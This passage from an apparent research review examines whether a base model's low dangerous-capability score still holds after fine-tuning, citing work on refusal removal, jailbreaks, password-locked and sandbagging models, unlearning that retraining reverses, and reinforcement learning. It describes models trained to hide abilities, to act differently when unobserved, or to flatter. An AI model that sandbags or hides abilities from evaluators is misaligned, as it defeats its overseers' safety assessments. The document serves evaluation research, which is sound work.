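Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured compliance and knowledge separately. They removed the refusals from Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and compared each with its original. Most of the originals complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests about biology, while the altered versions complied with up to 95 percent. Accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test, hardly changed, and ranged from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest. The researchers counted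 whichever of the four answer letters the model rated most probable as its answer, so a model that would have refused a question could still be scored correct on it.

They then multiplied compliance by accuracy to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability. For a model with 85 percent accuracy, a rise in compliance from 5 to 95 percent takes this product from about 0.04 to 0.81. The increase comes entirely from the model refusing less often, though it may still be a twentyfold increase in danger in terms of what a stranger could get out of the model. The product is only a rough proxy because the accuracy figure comes from fairly harmless questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous ones.

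In the models with refusals removed, the product grew with model size, since larger models know more. In the original models, it stayed low at nearly every size because they refused. A developer who tested only refusing models could therefore release a series of increasingly knowledgeable models and see almost no change in the test results.

### What removal costs in accuracy

Some ways of getting past refusals make the answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a neat way to measure this without having to judge whether weapons advice is any good. They taught models to refuse harmless subjects with known answers, such as school mathematics, then got around the refusals and checked the answers. They define the tax as

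jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy.

The jailbreak tax compares the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse with its accuracy on the questions it answered after the jailbreak. The remaining refusals therefore don't inflate the tax.

Some jailbreaks reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92 percent. A model that normally solves 94 percent of the problems would then solve about 8 percent. But fine-tuning the refusals away largely preserved accuracy, so the refusal training can't have destroyed the ability, and the loss came from the particular jailbreaks.

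Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's models on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 percent at its highest reasoning setting. Nikolić and colleagues had compared Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion weights and found that the loss did not shrink in the larger one. The two results are easier to reconcile because many of the jailbreaks in the later study made the question itself hard to read, and weaker models often failed to understand it while stronger ones managed to.

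Jailbreaks still reduce models' performance. Across all the models, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 21.8 percent on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0 percent on the one that required the least. In a preliminary trial on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40 percent.

All of these jailbreaks work through the prompt, but a derivative has different weights and can be given the question in plain form. The jailbreak tax is therefore a poor reason to expect a derivative to score lower than a helpful-only model. It is, however, a reason not to use jailbreaks to estimate ability. If a tester jailbroke the refusing assistant in the invented example to measure the helpful-only score, and the loss matched Haiku's average, the result would be 28 points instead of 42.

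Changing the weights can itself make a model perform worse. Dombrowski and colleagues found that when they removed refusals by fine-tuning, the quality of the models' written answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The drop did not appear in the multiple-choice scores. When they removed the refusal direction instead, quality stayed about the same.

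So removing refusals can damage a model, but doesn't always. A below-threshold verdict depends on the cases without damage, because V(B) is a maximum. A developer therefore can't claim extra headroom by subtracting an average loss from the helpful-only score.

### When a verdict covers the loss of refusals

The base model's verdict covers a derivative's loss of refusals if testers assessed a helpful-only version of the base model, but not if they assessed only the version that refuses. An organism that scores 42 in the invented example is therefore covered in the first case and not in the second, although its weights may hold the same knowledge in both. It may be harmless in the second case too, but its makers need other evidence to say so.

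A verdict based on multiple-choice questions is a partial exception. If the refusing model answered nearly all of them, its score is already close to what it would be without refusals, at least on that test.

The label "helpful-only" also needs checking. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* describes how loosely companies had used such terms by early 2025. Anthropic reported results for a "low-refusal" model without making clear how often it refused, and Meta described tests "without guardrails" in which the models still refused. If the helpful-only model in the example declined a tenth of the questions, its 42 points would imply a score of about 47 with full compliance. The paper also says a helpful-only model should be at least as capable as the released one in fields where neither refuses. If it is less capable there, it has probably been damaged in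 the way Dombrowski and colleagues measured, and its score is too low to cover an undamaged derivative.

Many organisms start from open-weight models, which often lack the kind of test needed here. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests under tampering. They knew of only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. The makers of an organism can fill part of this gap, because they have the weights and can test a version that doesn't refuse.

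Testing a helpful-only version of the base model accounts only for refusals. If a model organism scored 48 and a sound helpful-only version of its base scored 42, and the difference was too large to be chance, lost refusals could not explain the extra six points.

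## Hidden abilities that fine-tuning brings out and prompting misses

Those six points might come from a latent capability, which fine-tuning can bring out without teaching the model anything new. Developers who create a misaligned model by training it to flatter people, for example, might also bring out an ability in virology that they didn't intend to change.

Latent abilities are hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows which ones a model has. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same score before training, and that the score afterwards often doesn't show which it was. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability on purpose and checking whether fine-tuning brings it out.

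### Password-locked models

Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and two colleagues used this approach in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a certain sentence, the password, and to answer like a much weaker model when it didn't. For each problem x, the training data can include two kinds of example:

x → the weak model's answer

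password + x + password → a strong model's answer

The score with the password shows that the ability is in the weights and roughly how high fine-tuning should be able to raise the score. The score without it is what an ordinary tester would see. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked model without the password and measured how much of the gap between the two scores closed. For example, if a model scored 10 when locked, 50 with the password and 46 after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning would have recovered 36 of the 40 hidden points, or 90 percent.

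The experiments covered four main tasks: 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code whose mistakes the model had to explain, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The locked models were DeepSeek and Mistral models with about 7 billion weights. On the three written tasks, they imitated a model with 1 billion weights unless the prompt included the password.

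Very little training was needed to undo the lock. On the written tasks, a single demonstration (one problem with a good answer) was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a page of working and is easier to memorize. Training on reference explanations of faulty code quickly improved the model's own explanations, but they stayed well below the score the model reached with the password. They came very close to that score when the demonstrations were written by the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate.

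So if a base model has an ability hidden in this way, V(B) rises almost as soon as the budget B is above zero. A tester who uses only prompts would miss an ability that someone could recover by fine-tuning on a handful of examples.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The model attempts a problem, a grader marks it right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faulty code. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated the 1-billion-weight model, because that smaller model almost never solved the problems.

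The model's initial success rate matters so much because reinforcement learning needs correct answers to build on. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64. If it gets one answer in 100 right, a round contains about six correct answers. If it gets one in 100,000 right, a round has only a 0.6 percent chance of containing any, so the 64 answers it trains on are nearly always all wrong. A little supervised training on mediocre answers helped by giving the reinforcement learning some successes to work with.

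### Training on one subject unlocks others

Fine-tuning can restore hidden abilities it did not target, which is the result that matters most for model organisms. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from one domain and tested them on the others. In mathematics, training on one branch or one level of difficulty restored the rest as fully as training on all of them. When they locked a single model in both programming and mathematics, training on either one restored the other too. On MMLU, recovery also spread between subjects, though how well depended on the subject.

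They then gave each domain its own password, so that a model might answer biology questions well only with the biology password and history questions well only with the history password. Training on one domain still restored the others about as strongly, even with few demonstrations. But the separate passwords hid less performance to begin with than a shared one had, because the models scored higher without the right password and lower with it.

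The researchers suggest that answering correctly in general is more salient to the model than answering correctly in biology. If so, training on correct history answers shifts the model toward correct answers in all subjects.

A narrow fine-tune could therefore restore several suppressed abilities in a base model unintentionally. Suppose a developer trained a model to do badly at both weapons chemistry and hacking, and someone else fine-tunes it to stop halfway through task lists when nobody is watching. The new training data might include many ordinary, competent answers for the cases where somebody is watching. Those answers could act as demonstrations and restore both abilities, even though whoever fine-tuned the model had no interest in either and would have no reason to check.

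Training on poor answers can have the same effect, but more weakly. As a sanity check, the researchers fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers, which should have taught them nothing. Correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The researchers consider this increase spurious and could remove it only for MMLU. It is much too small to explain the main results, but it means that fine-tuning might partly unlock a model even when the training data contains no good answers.

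The model also underperformed on a subject that the researchers had left out of the locking. Training a model to do badly at one thing could therefore lower its other scores too.

All of this depends on the abilities being suppressed in some shared way that training can undo. An ordinary base model may score poorly on chemistry because it doesn't know much chemistry, in which case there is no hidden ability for fine-tuning to bring out.

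### Harder locks

A skeptic could object that these locks were easy to remove because a short fine-tune had put them there. Earlier work by Jain and colleagues, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), supports the objection. They fine-tuned models to stop producing stories with a twist, and further fine-tuning easily brought the ability back.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested the objection on toy models with 18 million weights, trained to apply a chain of simple functions to numbers. Models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned it later, though the number was still small.

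In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied more realistic locks. They started with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that could find software flaws and trained versions of it to withhold the flaws that a weaker model would miss. On the test problems, the original model found about 71 percent of these harder flaws and the weaker model found about 8 percent. They compared several older ways of training models to hide abilities, including password-locking, with their own new method.

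Most of the older designs showed their hidden abilities after fine-tuning on harmless chat replies unrelated to software flaws. This fine-tuning is closer to making a misaligned organism than the experiments with different MMLU subjects are. The replies came from the weaker model, so they are unlikely to have taught the organisms to find the harder flaws.

One older design withstood this training. It used a separate component to recognize hard problems and divert them to a false answer. The new organism, which Finke and colleagues trained to resist tampering, also held up better, though they rate its resistance to training as only partial and say stronger methods may succeed. Unrelated fine-tuning therefore removes some locks but not others, so a developer who has not tried it on a base model can't assume the model's locks will hold.

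### Knowledge that unlearning was meant to erase

The closest thing to a password lock in ordinary practice is probably unlearning, which is training meant to erase chosen knowledge from a finished model. A developer could use it to bring a model's score below a threshold. Whether the verdict would then cover models fine-tuned from it depends on whether unlearning erased the knowledge or only made it hard to reach.

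Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a clever way to tell. They collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of 20th-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining could not teach the held-out answers, so any that came back must still have been in the weights. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They defined

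recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for all three unlearning methods tested. The facts included event dates, MMLU questions and a filtered set of the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge. In these tests, unlearning was mild enough to lower the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. When the researchers applied one method strongly enough to reduce that accuracy to 25 percent, retraining still recovered much of the supposedly erased knowledge.

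The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 53 percent. Guessing alone earns 25 percent, so that would be 28 of the original model's 35 points above chance, or about 80 percent of its knowledge.

The results were different for facts the model learned late. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays, taught the birthdays to the model by fine-tuning, and then applied unlearning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 percent, which may be little better than guessing. So unlearning can sometimes erase recently learned facts. But most of a base model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so the higher rates for facts learned earlier are a better guide to what a derivative might recover.

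They also tried to make the knowledge harder to recover by training a model to hide some birthdays while still giving others. The model's accuracy was originally 98 percent. It fell to 35 percent on the hidden birthdays, and retraining quickly raised it to 83 percent. The test could still miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different part of a model's weights, and it covers facts, not skills such as programming.

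In these experiments, the retraining used facts of the same kind as the missing ones. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that even training on unrelated data could almost completely restore a model's earlier performance. They also found that putting five worked examples in the prompt, or rewording the question, could raise accuracy on the unlearning tests more than tenfold, so better prompting would have exposed some of the knowledge without any training.

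The makers of a model organism can therefore learn very little from a below-threshold verdict that depends on unlearning, unless the testers also retrained the model and the score stayed low. Training the organism might bring the knowledge back even if the data is unrelated to the dangerous subject.

### How few numbers have to change

Fine-tuning can bring out much of a model's latent ability while changing very few of its weights, so a light fine-tune is little reassurance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that trained only a small, random subset of weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent.

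Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further. They trained a handful of numbers that together adjusted the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems:

| Numbers trained | Score after reinforcement learning | Score after supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
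| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of text, which is too little to hold a mathematics course. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training may only have changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They think reinforcement learning has the advantage because a right-or-wrong mark gives the model a small, clean signal, whereas supervised training also makes it absorb irrelevant details of each demonstration.

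The experiments covered only mathematics, and the results varied by model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best scores, so the effect may be stronger in today's largest models. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports a similar pattern for training data, where a few bits of information in a single example can bring out much of an existing ability, while teaching a new one takes orders of magnitude more information.

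Even the smallest standard LoRA fine-tune of an 8-billion-weight Llama model trains about 3 million numbers, more than 200,000 times as many as the thirteen in the experiment. Almost any organism's training is therefore large enough to bring out a latent ability, and its makers can't rule this out on the grounds that the fine-tune was light.

An organism's training could bring out hidden mathematical ability, but that does not make it likely. Training set the thirteen numbers by rewarding correct mathematics. An organism's training rewards flattery or unfinished tasks, and there is no general reason why that should improve the model's mathematics. The evidence that it could happen by accident comes from the experiments on unrelated data, which used abilities that researchers had deliberately suppressed.

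Training only some of a model's weights might also help to find hidden propensities. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* proposes training a random fraction of the weights on blatant examples of a bad behavior. The hypothesis is that a model that already has the behavior will learn it more fully under this restriction than one that doesn't.

### The search for natural cases

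This would matter little if testing never missed abilities in ordinary models. Greenblatt and colleagues built their locked models partly because "only a few natural elicitation failures are known". Two years later, Finke and colleagues still say that naturally occurring cases of models withholding knowledge are limited. There are some real gaps between the abilities shown by prompting and by fine-tuning, but they are hard to interpret.

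The most systematic evidence comes from *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Below a certain level of general ability, models do little better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K when prompted with a few worked examples. Some of these weaker models begin to succeed after fine-tuning on the task, so a test based on prompts can miss almost all of an ability that fine-tuning brings out. Some of that ability may be newly learned, though, because even weaker models began to succeed with more training data.

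New learning is a much less plausible explanation when the training data is a single problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one mathematics problem that it could usually solve already. Yet its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, as high as after training on 1,209 problems. The same training also raised its score on an easy set of science questions from 48.0 to 55.8 percent. Training on a single problem from one branch of mathematics often improved scores in other branches too.

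This looks like a natural case of what happened in the locked models, where a narrow fine-tune brought out abilities well beyond its subject. However, Wang and colleagues found that for some training problems, the improvement may come mainly from the model learning to format its answers as expected.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how large that effect can be. Many automatic graders look for the answer inside a special box. Models trained on mathematics had learned to use the box, while the base models usually wrote something like "The correct answer is B" in plain text, which some graders missed. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, across four pairs of 7-billion-weight models, the trained models scored an average of 22.5 points higher than their base models. The gap fell to 4.0 points when Lyu regraded the same answers with a grader that accepted both styles. Formatting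 therefore accounted for about 82 percent of the apparent improvement in these pairs, but almost none of it in a pair of 32-billion-weight models trained differently.

The missing points in Lyu's experiment came from a flaw in the test, which a developer could fix by reading some of the base model's wrong answers. A developer who doesn't read them might report a base score that is far too low. An organism that happened to learn the expected format could then appear to have gained a dangerous ability that the base model already had.

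Contamination is another problem. If a model saw the test problems in pretraining, fine-tuning may only help it recall them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that several methods with weak or even random rewards improved Qwen2.5's performance in mathematics but failed to transfer to two other model families, Llama and OLMo. That makes Qwen a poor model to generalize from. But Wang and colleagues also reported substantial gains from one example on a small Llama model, so contamination probably isn't the whole explanation.

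Prompting can sometimes close a natural gap too. Willison (2024), who blogs about language models, describes experiments in which GPT-4o at first played chess badly. Its play improved greatly when the prompt included three examples, and also when it had to repeat the earlier moves before choosing the next one. With these and other changes, it played almost as well as an older OpenAI model that was unusually good at chess. The ability was latent, but a persistent tester could have found it without changing the weights.

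The evidence from natural cases is therefore limited, coming mostly from school mathematics, general knowledge and chess, often in small models, and some of it is measurement error. No published case seems to show a fine-tune made for another purpose bringing out a dangerous ability that careful prompting had missed. This is mildly reassuring, but finding such a case would require testing the same dangerous ability before and after an unrelated fine-tune, and people who train models to be flattering, for example, have little reason to do that.

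The locked models may also make natural abilities look easier to bring out than they are. Their training included many strong answers to the tested tasks, so good performance was easy to bring out even after locking. Greenblatt and colleagues expect that fine-tuning may need many more examples when good answers are less salient, so one demonstration is probably too few to close a natural gap.

### When fine-tuning misses an ability too

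Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate demonstrations, so mediocre demonstrations can keep its score down. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below what they could do with the password. Adding more demonstrations of the same quality didn't bring them up to that level. The researchers point out that this weakens some of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

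The problem becomes serious when a model is better than anyone who could write demonstrations for it. Redwood Research adds that a model's best strategy may look nothing like a human's. In one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent to imitate the experts could make it perform worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this, but it only works if someone can recognize a good answer and the model occasionally produces one.

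The training method also matters. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with a more targeted way of editing the weights to recover a suppressed ability. On a 24-billion-weight Mistral model, the targeted method did better with four demonstrations than full fine-tuning did with sixteen. Full fine-tuning results also varied more between runs, particularly with few demonstrations. A tester who fine-tunes once with one standard method may easily miss the best score available for the same budget.

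Models that underperform deliberately may be harder still to elicit than password-locked ones, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns.

Experiments with locked models can't show how often fine-tuning misses an ability in practice. Redwood Research observes that these experiments only test whether a method can recover performance that researchers have already seen. If nobody has ever drawn out an ability, researchers can't build a locked model to test whether fine-tuning recovers it.

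This problem is manageable for a small open-weight base model. Stronger models can supply good demonstrations, and the makers of a model organism can fine-tune the base model several times on a stand-in for the dangerous task and take the best score. For a model near the frontier, there may be no better demonstrator, so a low score after fine-tuning is weaker evidence and must be further below the threshold to support the verdict.

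## When fine-tuning adds knowledge the base model lacked

Fine-tuning can also raise a score by teaching a model something new. If an organism's extra six points came from new knowledge, even very thorough prompting of the base model would not have produced them, because that knowledge wasn't in its weights.

### Telling teaching from elicitation

The amount of data an improvement took is a clue to whether fine-tuning taught the model something new or drew out what it already knew. A single demonstration often unlocked the password-locked models, and one example can't teach a model virology, so a jump in score after a handful of examples suggests that the model already had the knowledge. Slow improvement over thousands of documents suggests that the model learned something new, although an inefficient training method could also cause it.

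A rise in the score on material left out of the training, as in Deeb and Roger's unlearning experiments, is a better clue that the model already had the knowledge. This test is less reliable for skills, because a model that has just learned a method for solving equations will also solve equations it hasn't seen.

Testers can also give the base model the same task many times to see whether it ever succeeds. If it occasionally does, fine-tuning may only have to make it succeed more often.

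A model that never completes a task may still be able to do every part of it. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes measuring both how often a base model produces a complete solution and how well it carries out each step when the steps are set up for it. If it does well on both, reinforcement learning (RL) can amplify its existing ability. If it can do the steps but almost never puts them together, the problem is composition. If it can't do the steps either, it probably has to learn them from new data. But a badly chosen list of steps could make an existing skill look absent.

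A below-threshold verdict may not hold after fine-tuning if the base model can do the steps of a task but not the whole task. Qu's experiments used artificial tasks and three small language models. Some models that had mastered every step failed to improve under RL because they never produced a complete solution for the training to reward. After a modest amount of supervised training on combining the steps, RL produced large gains. If a base model fails at a long dangerous task, testers should therefore test the steps separately before concluding that the model is far below the threshold.

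### Counting successes over many tries

The usual measure of success over many tries is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem 2 percent of the time, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is 0.98^256, or about 0.6 percent, so its pass@256 is about 99.4 percent.

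For a whole test, researchers average pass@k over the problems, and two models with the same single-try score can differ widely when given more tries. A model with a 2 percent chance on every problem scores 2 percent with one try and 99.4 percent with 256. A model that always solves 2 percent of the problems and never solves the rest scores 2 percent however often it tries. With enough tries, training that rewards correct answers can reinforce successes on nearly every problem in the first model, but on only 2 percent of them in the second.

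In practice nobody knows p. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a standard estimate. They draw n answers to a problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With ten answers, two of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible choices and 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate is about 78 percent.

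A model that scores zero on pass@256 may still be able to solve the task. A model with a 1 percent success rate would fail all 256 times in about one case out of 13. Guessing alone can also produce a high score. A model that picks at random on a four-option question has a 99 percent chance of being right at least once in 16 tries, so pass@k is useless for multiple-choice tests such as WMDP. It needs tasks with written answers and a reliable way to grade them, which is easier to arrange for programming than for laboratory biology.

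### Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to measure what RL adds to a model when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. They compared base models of 7 billion to 32 billion weights with versions trained this way, on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one try, but as the number of tries grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

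One of their experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved with 1 try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The training nearly tripled the one-try score but slightly reduced the range of problems the model could ever solve. On a set of 30 harder problems, a trained version of the same base model solved 19, while the base model solved those 19 plus four more. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce.

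If that holds generally, it would be very useful for below-threshold verdicts. Testers could run a helpful-only base model 256 times on each dangerous task, and the result would roughly bound what any RL derivative could score, without training one. The bound would be loose, but it would err on the safe side. With a threshold of 60 percent, the base model in the table would be over the limit at 69.1 percent, although the trained versions never got above 28.3 percent with one try.

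Base models may reach high pass@k scores partly by landing on the right answer after bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a success only when the reasoning is also correct, and reports that by this measure RL improves scores at every number of tries up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had checked for lucky guesses by hand. Of 25 very hard school problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution. That is reassuring for those problems, but the sample is small.

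Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object to the use of averages. Once a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 is already almost 100 percent. Further training on that problem can't raise the figure but can make the model's answers less varied, so that it loses rare solutions to other problems. They followed the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary RL, the model began to solve some of them but stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so the average fell and hid the gains. A model can therefore learn to do some things its base practically never did even as its average falls, and those few things might be what matters for a dangerous ability.

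*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest counterexample. The researchers wrote puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 tries each. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, because it never produced one. The researchers then gave partial credit for a while before going back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model still solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles, then it improved abruptly and eventually solved all of them. A verdict that treated the original pass@128 score of zero as the limit of what the model could reach after fine-tuning would have been wrong by 100 percentage points.

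Sun and colleagues also describe earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who reported that prolonged RL extended what a model could do on letter puzzles that its base did poorly on. Sun and colleagues caution that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell why the model improved.

The amount of training matters because RL can reinforce only behavior that occurs during training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this with very small models trained from scratch on a puzzle game. The models had to learn to change tools after repeated failures. In training, a model makes a group of attempts at each puzzle, and the group can teach the new behavior only if at least one attempt uses it and wins. A run had an even chance of learning the behavior when the expected number of such groups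 over the whole run was about 35. When the base model changed tools too rarely, no run learned to do it on the normal training budget, but 15 of 20 runs did with four to eight times that budget. The earlier failures were therefore due to the budget rather than a limit of the model, and V(B) generally behaves this way.

A little outside help can have a similar effect. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, alternated RL with training on a teacher's worked solutions, using 20 problems in each of three rounds. Across five models, this raised pass@256 in mathematics by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The case also shows that the tests for teaching can give conflicting results. Sixty examples is so little data that it suggests elicitation, yet the models began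 solving problems they had not solved in 256 tries, which suggests teaching.

Studies in 2026 also found more evidence for sharpening. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied a 1-billion-weight model whose one-try score on grade-school mathematics rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent after RL. Before that training, it could already solve 94.5 percent of the problems within 256 tries. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the base version of a small Qwen model solved, within 64 tries, all 29 of the examined problems that the model had got right only after RL. But it also finds that longer training produces a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

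The starting point also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL only sharpened models that had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, but it raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. Thirty-two tries are too few to establish whether RL added an ability the checkpoint lacked, since a model with a 1 percent success rate would still fail all of them nearly three-quarters of the time.

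By late 2026, the two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RL can only reweight what the base model already produces, but limits this claim to training without outside exploration. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) holds that RL can teach behavior the base model almost never shows, if the rewards are accurate and frequent enough to guide it. Both claims can be true, and the remaining disagreement is partly about wording, because a solution that turns up once in a million tries could be counted as either present in the base model or absent from it.

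A verdict can treat the base model's score over many tries as a fair forecast of what ordinary pass-or-fail RL will achieve, but not as an upper limit. A fine-tuned model can exceed that score if its trainers give partial credit, supply worked solutions or train it for longer, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model given much more RL would overtake its base model.

### Language models that never read the material

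Missing knowledge is hard to find in mathematics, because every modern base model was trained on a lot of mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To make sure that some of the models lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons, they first filtered out documents likely to contain it. The stricter filter removed between 8 and 10 percent of the documents.

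The researchers measured the result with the biology questions in WMDP. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of those questions right, so the researchers dropped every question that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also made a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second test. Their general knowledge did not suffer.

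The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps to try to restore the missing knowledge. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models remained, whereas safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but fine-tuning an unfiltered model on the same text quickly undid a safeguard that had suppressed the knowledge. We would expect this difference if the filtered models lacked the knowledge and the safeguard only hid it, since unrelated training can restore only knowledge a model already has.

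This is the best evidence so far for relying on a base model's verdict. The organism in the earlier example was trained on 10 million tokens of data unrelated to biology, about a thirtieth of the amount these models withstood. If a base model scores low because it was never trained on the material, a fine-tune like that is very unlikely to add the missing knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. They concede that 305 million tokens isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are fairly harmless substitutes for truly dangerous material. Their models were also small and weaker than other open models of their size. The filtered models could still use biological information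 when someone put it in the prompt, so a verdict about what a model knows does not cover the same model with access to outside documents.

A fine-tuned model could score higher on a dangerous-knowledge test without having learned anything new. When the researchers trained models on deliberately false biology, they expected scores to fall, but scores often rose. They suspect that the false documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

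Evidence like this is available for few verdicts. Several leading developers say they filter their pretraining data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that had published exactly what it removed or how well the removal worked.

### Protein models that never saw a virus

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on protein language models and got a much less comforting result. These models learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They can't read English or answer questions, but biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein.

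The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at them, and this gap grew with model size. Performance on other proteins stayed about the same. From the smallest model to the largest, predictions of viral mutations improved by 0.196 with viral proteins in the data and by 0.071 without them, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory measurements. For non-viral proteins, both versions improved by 0.23.

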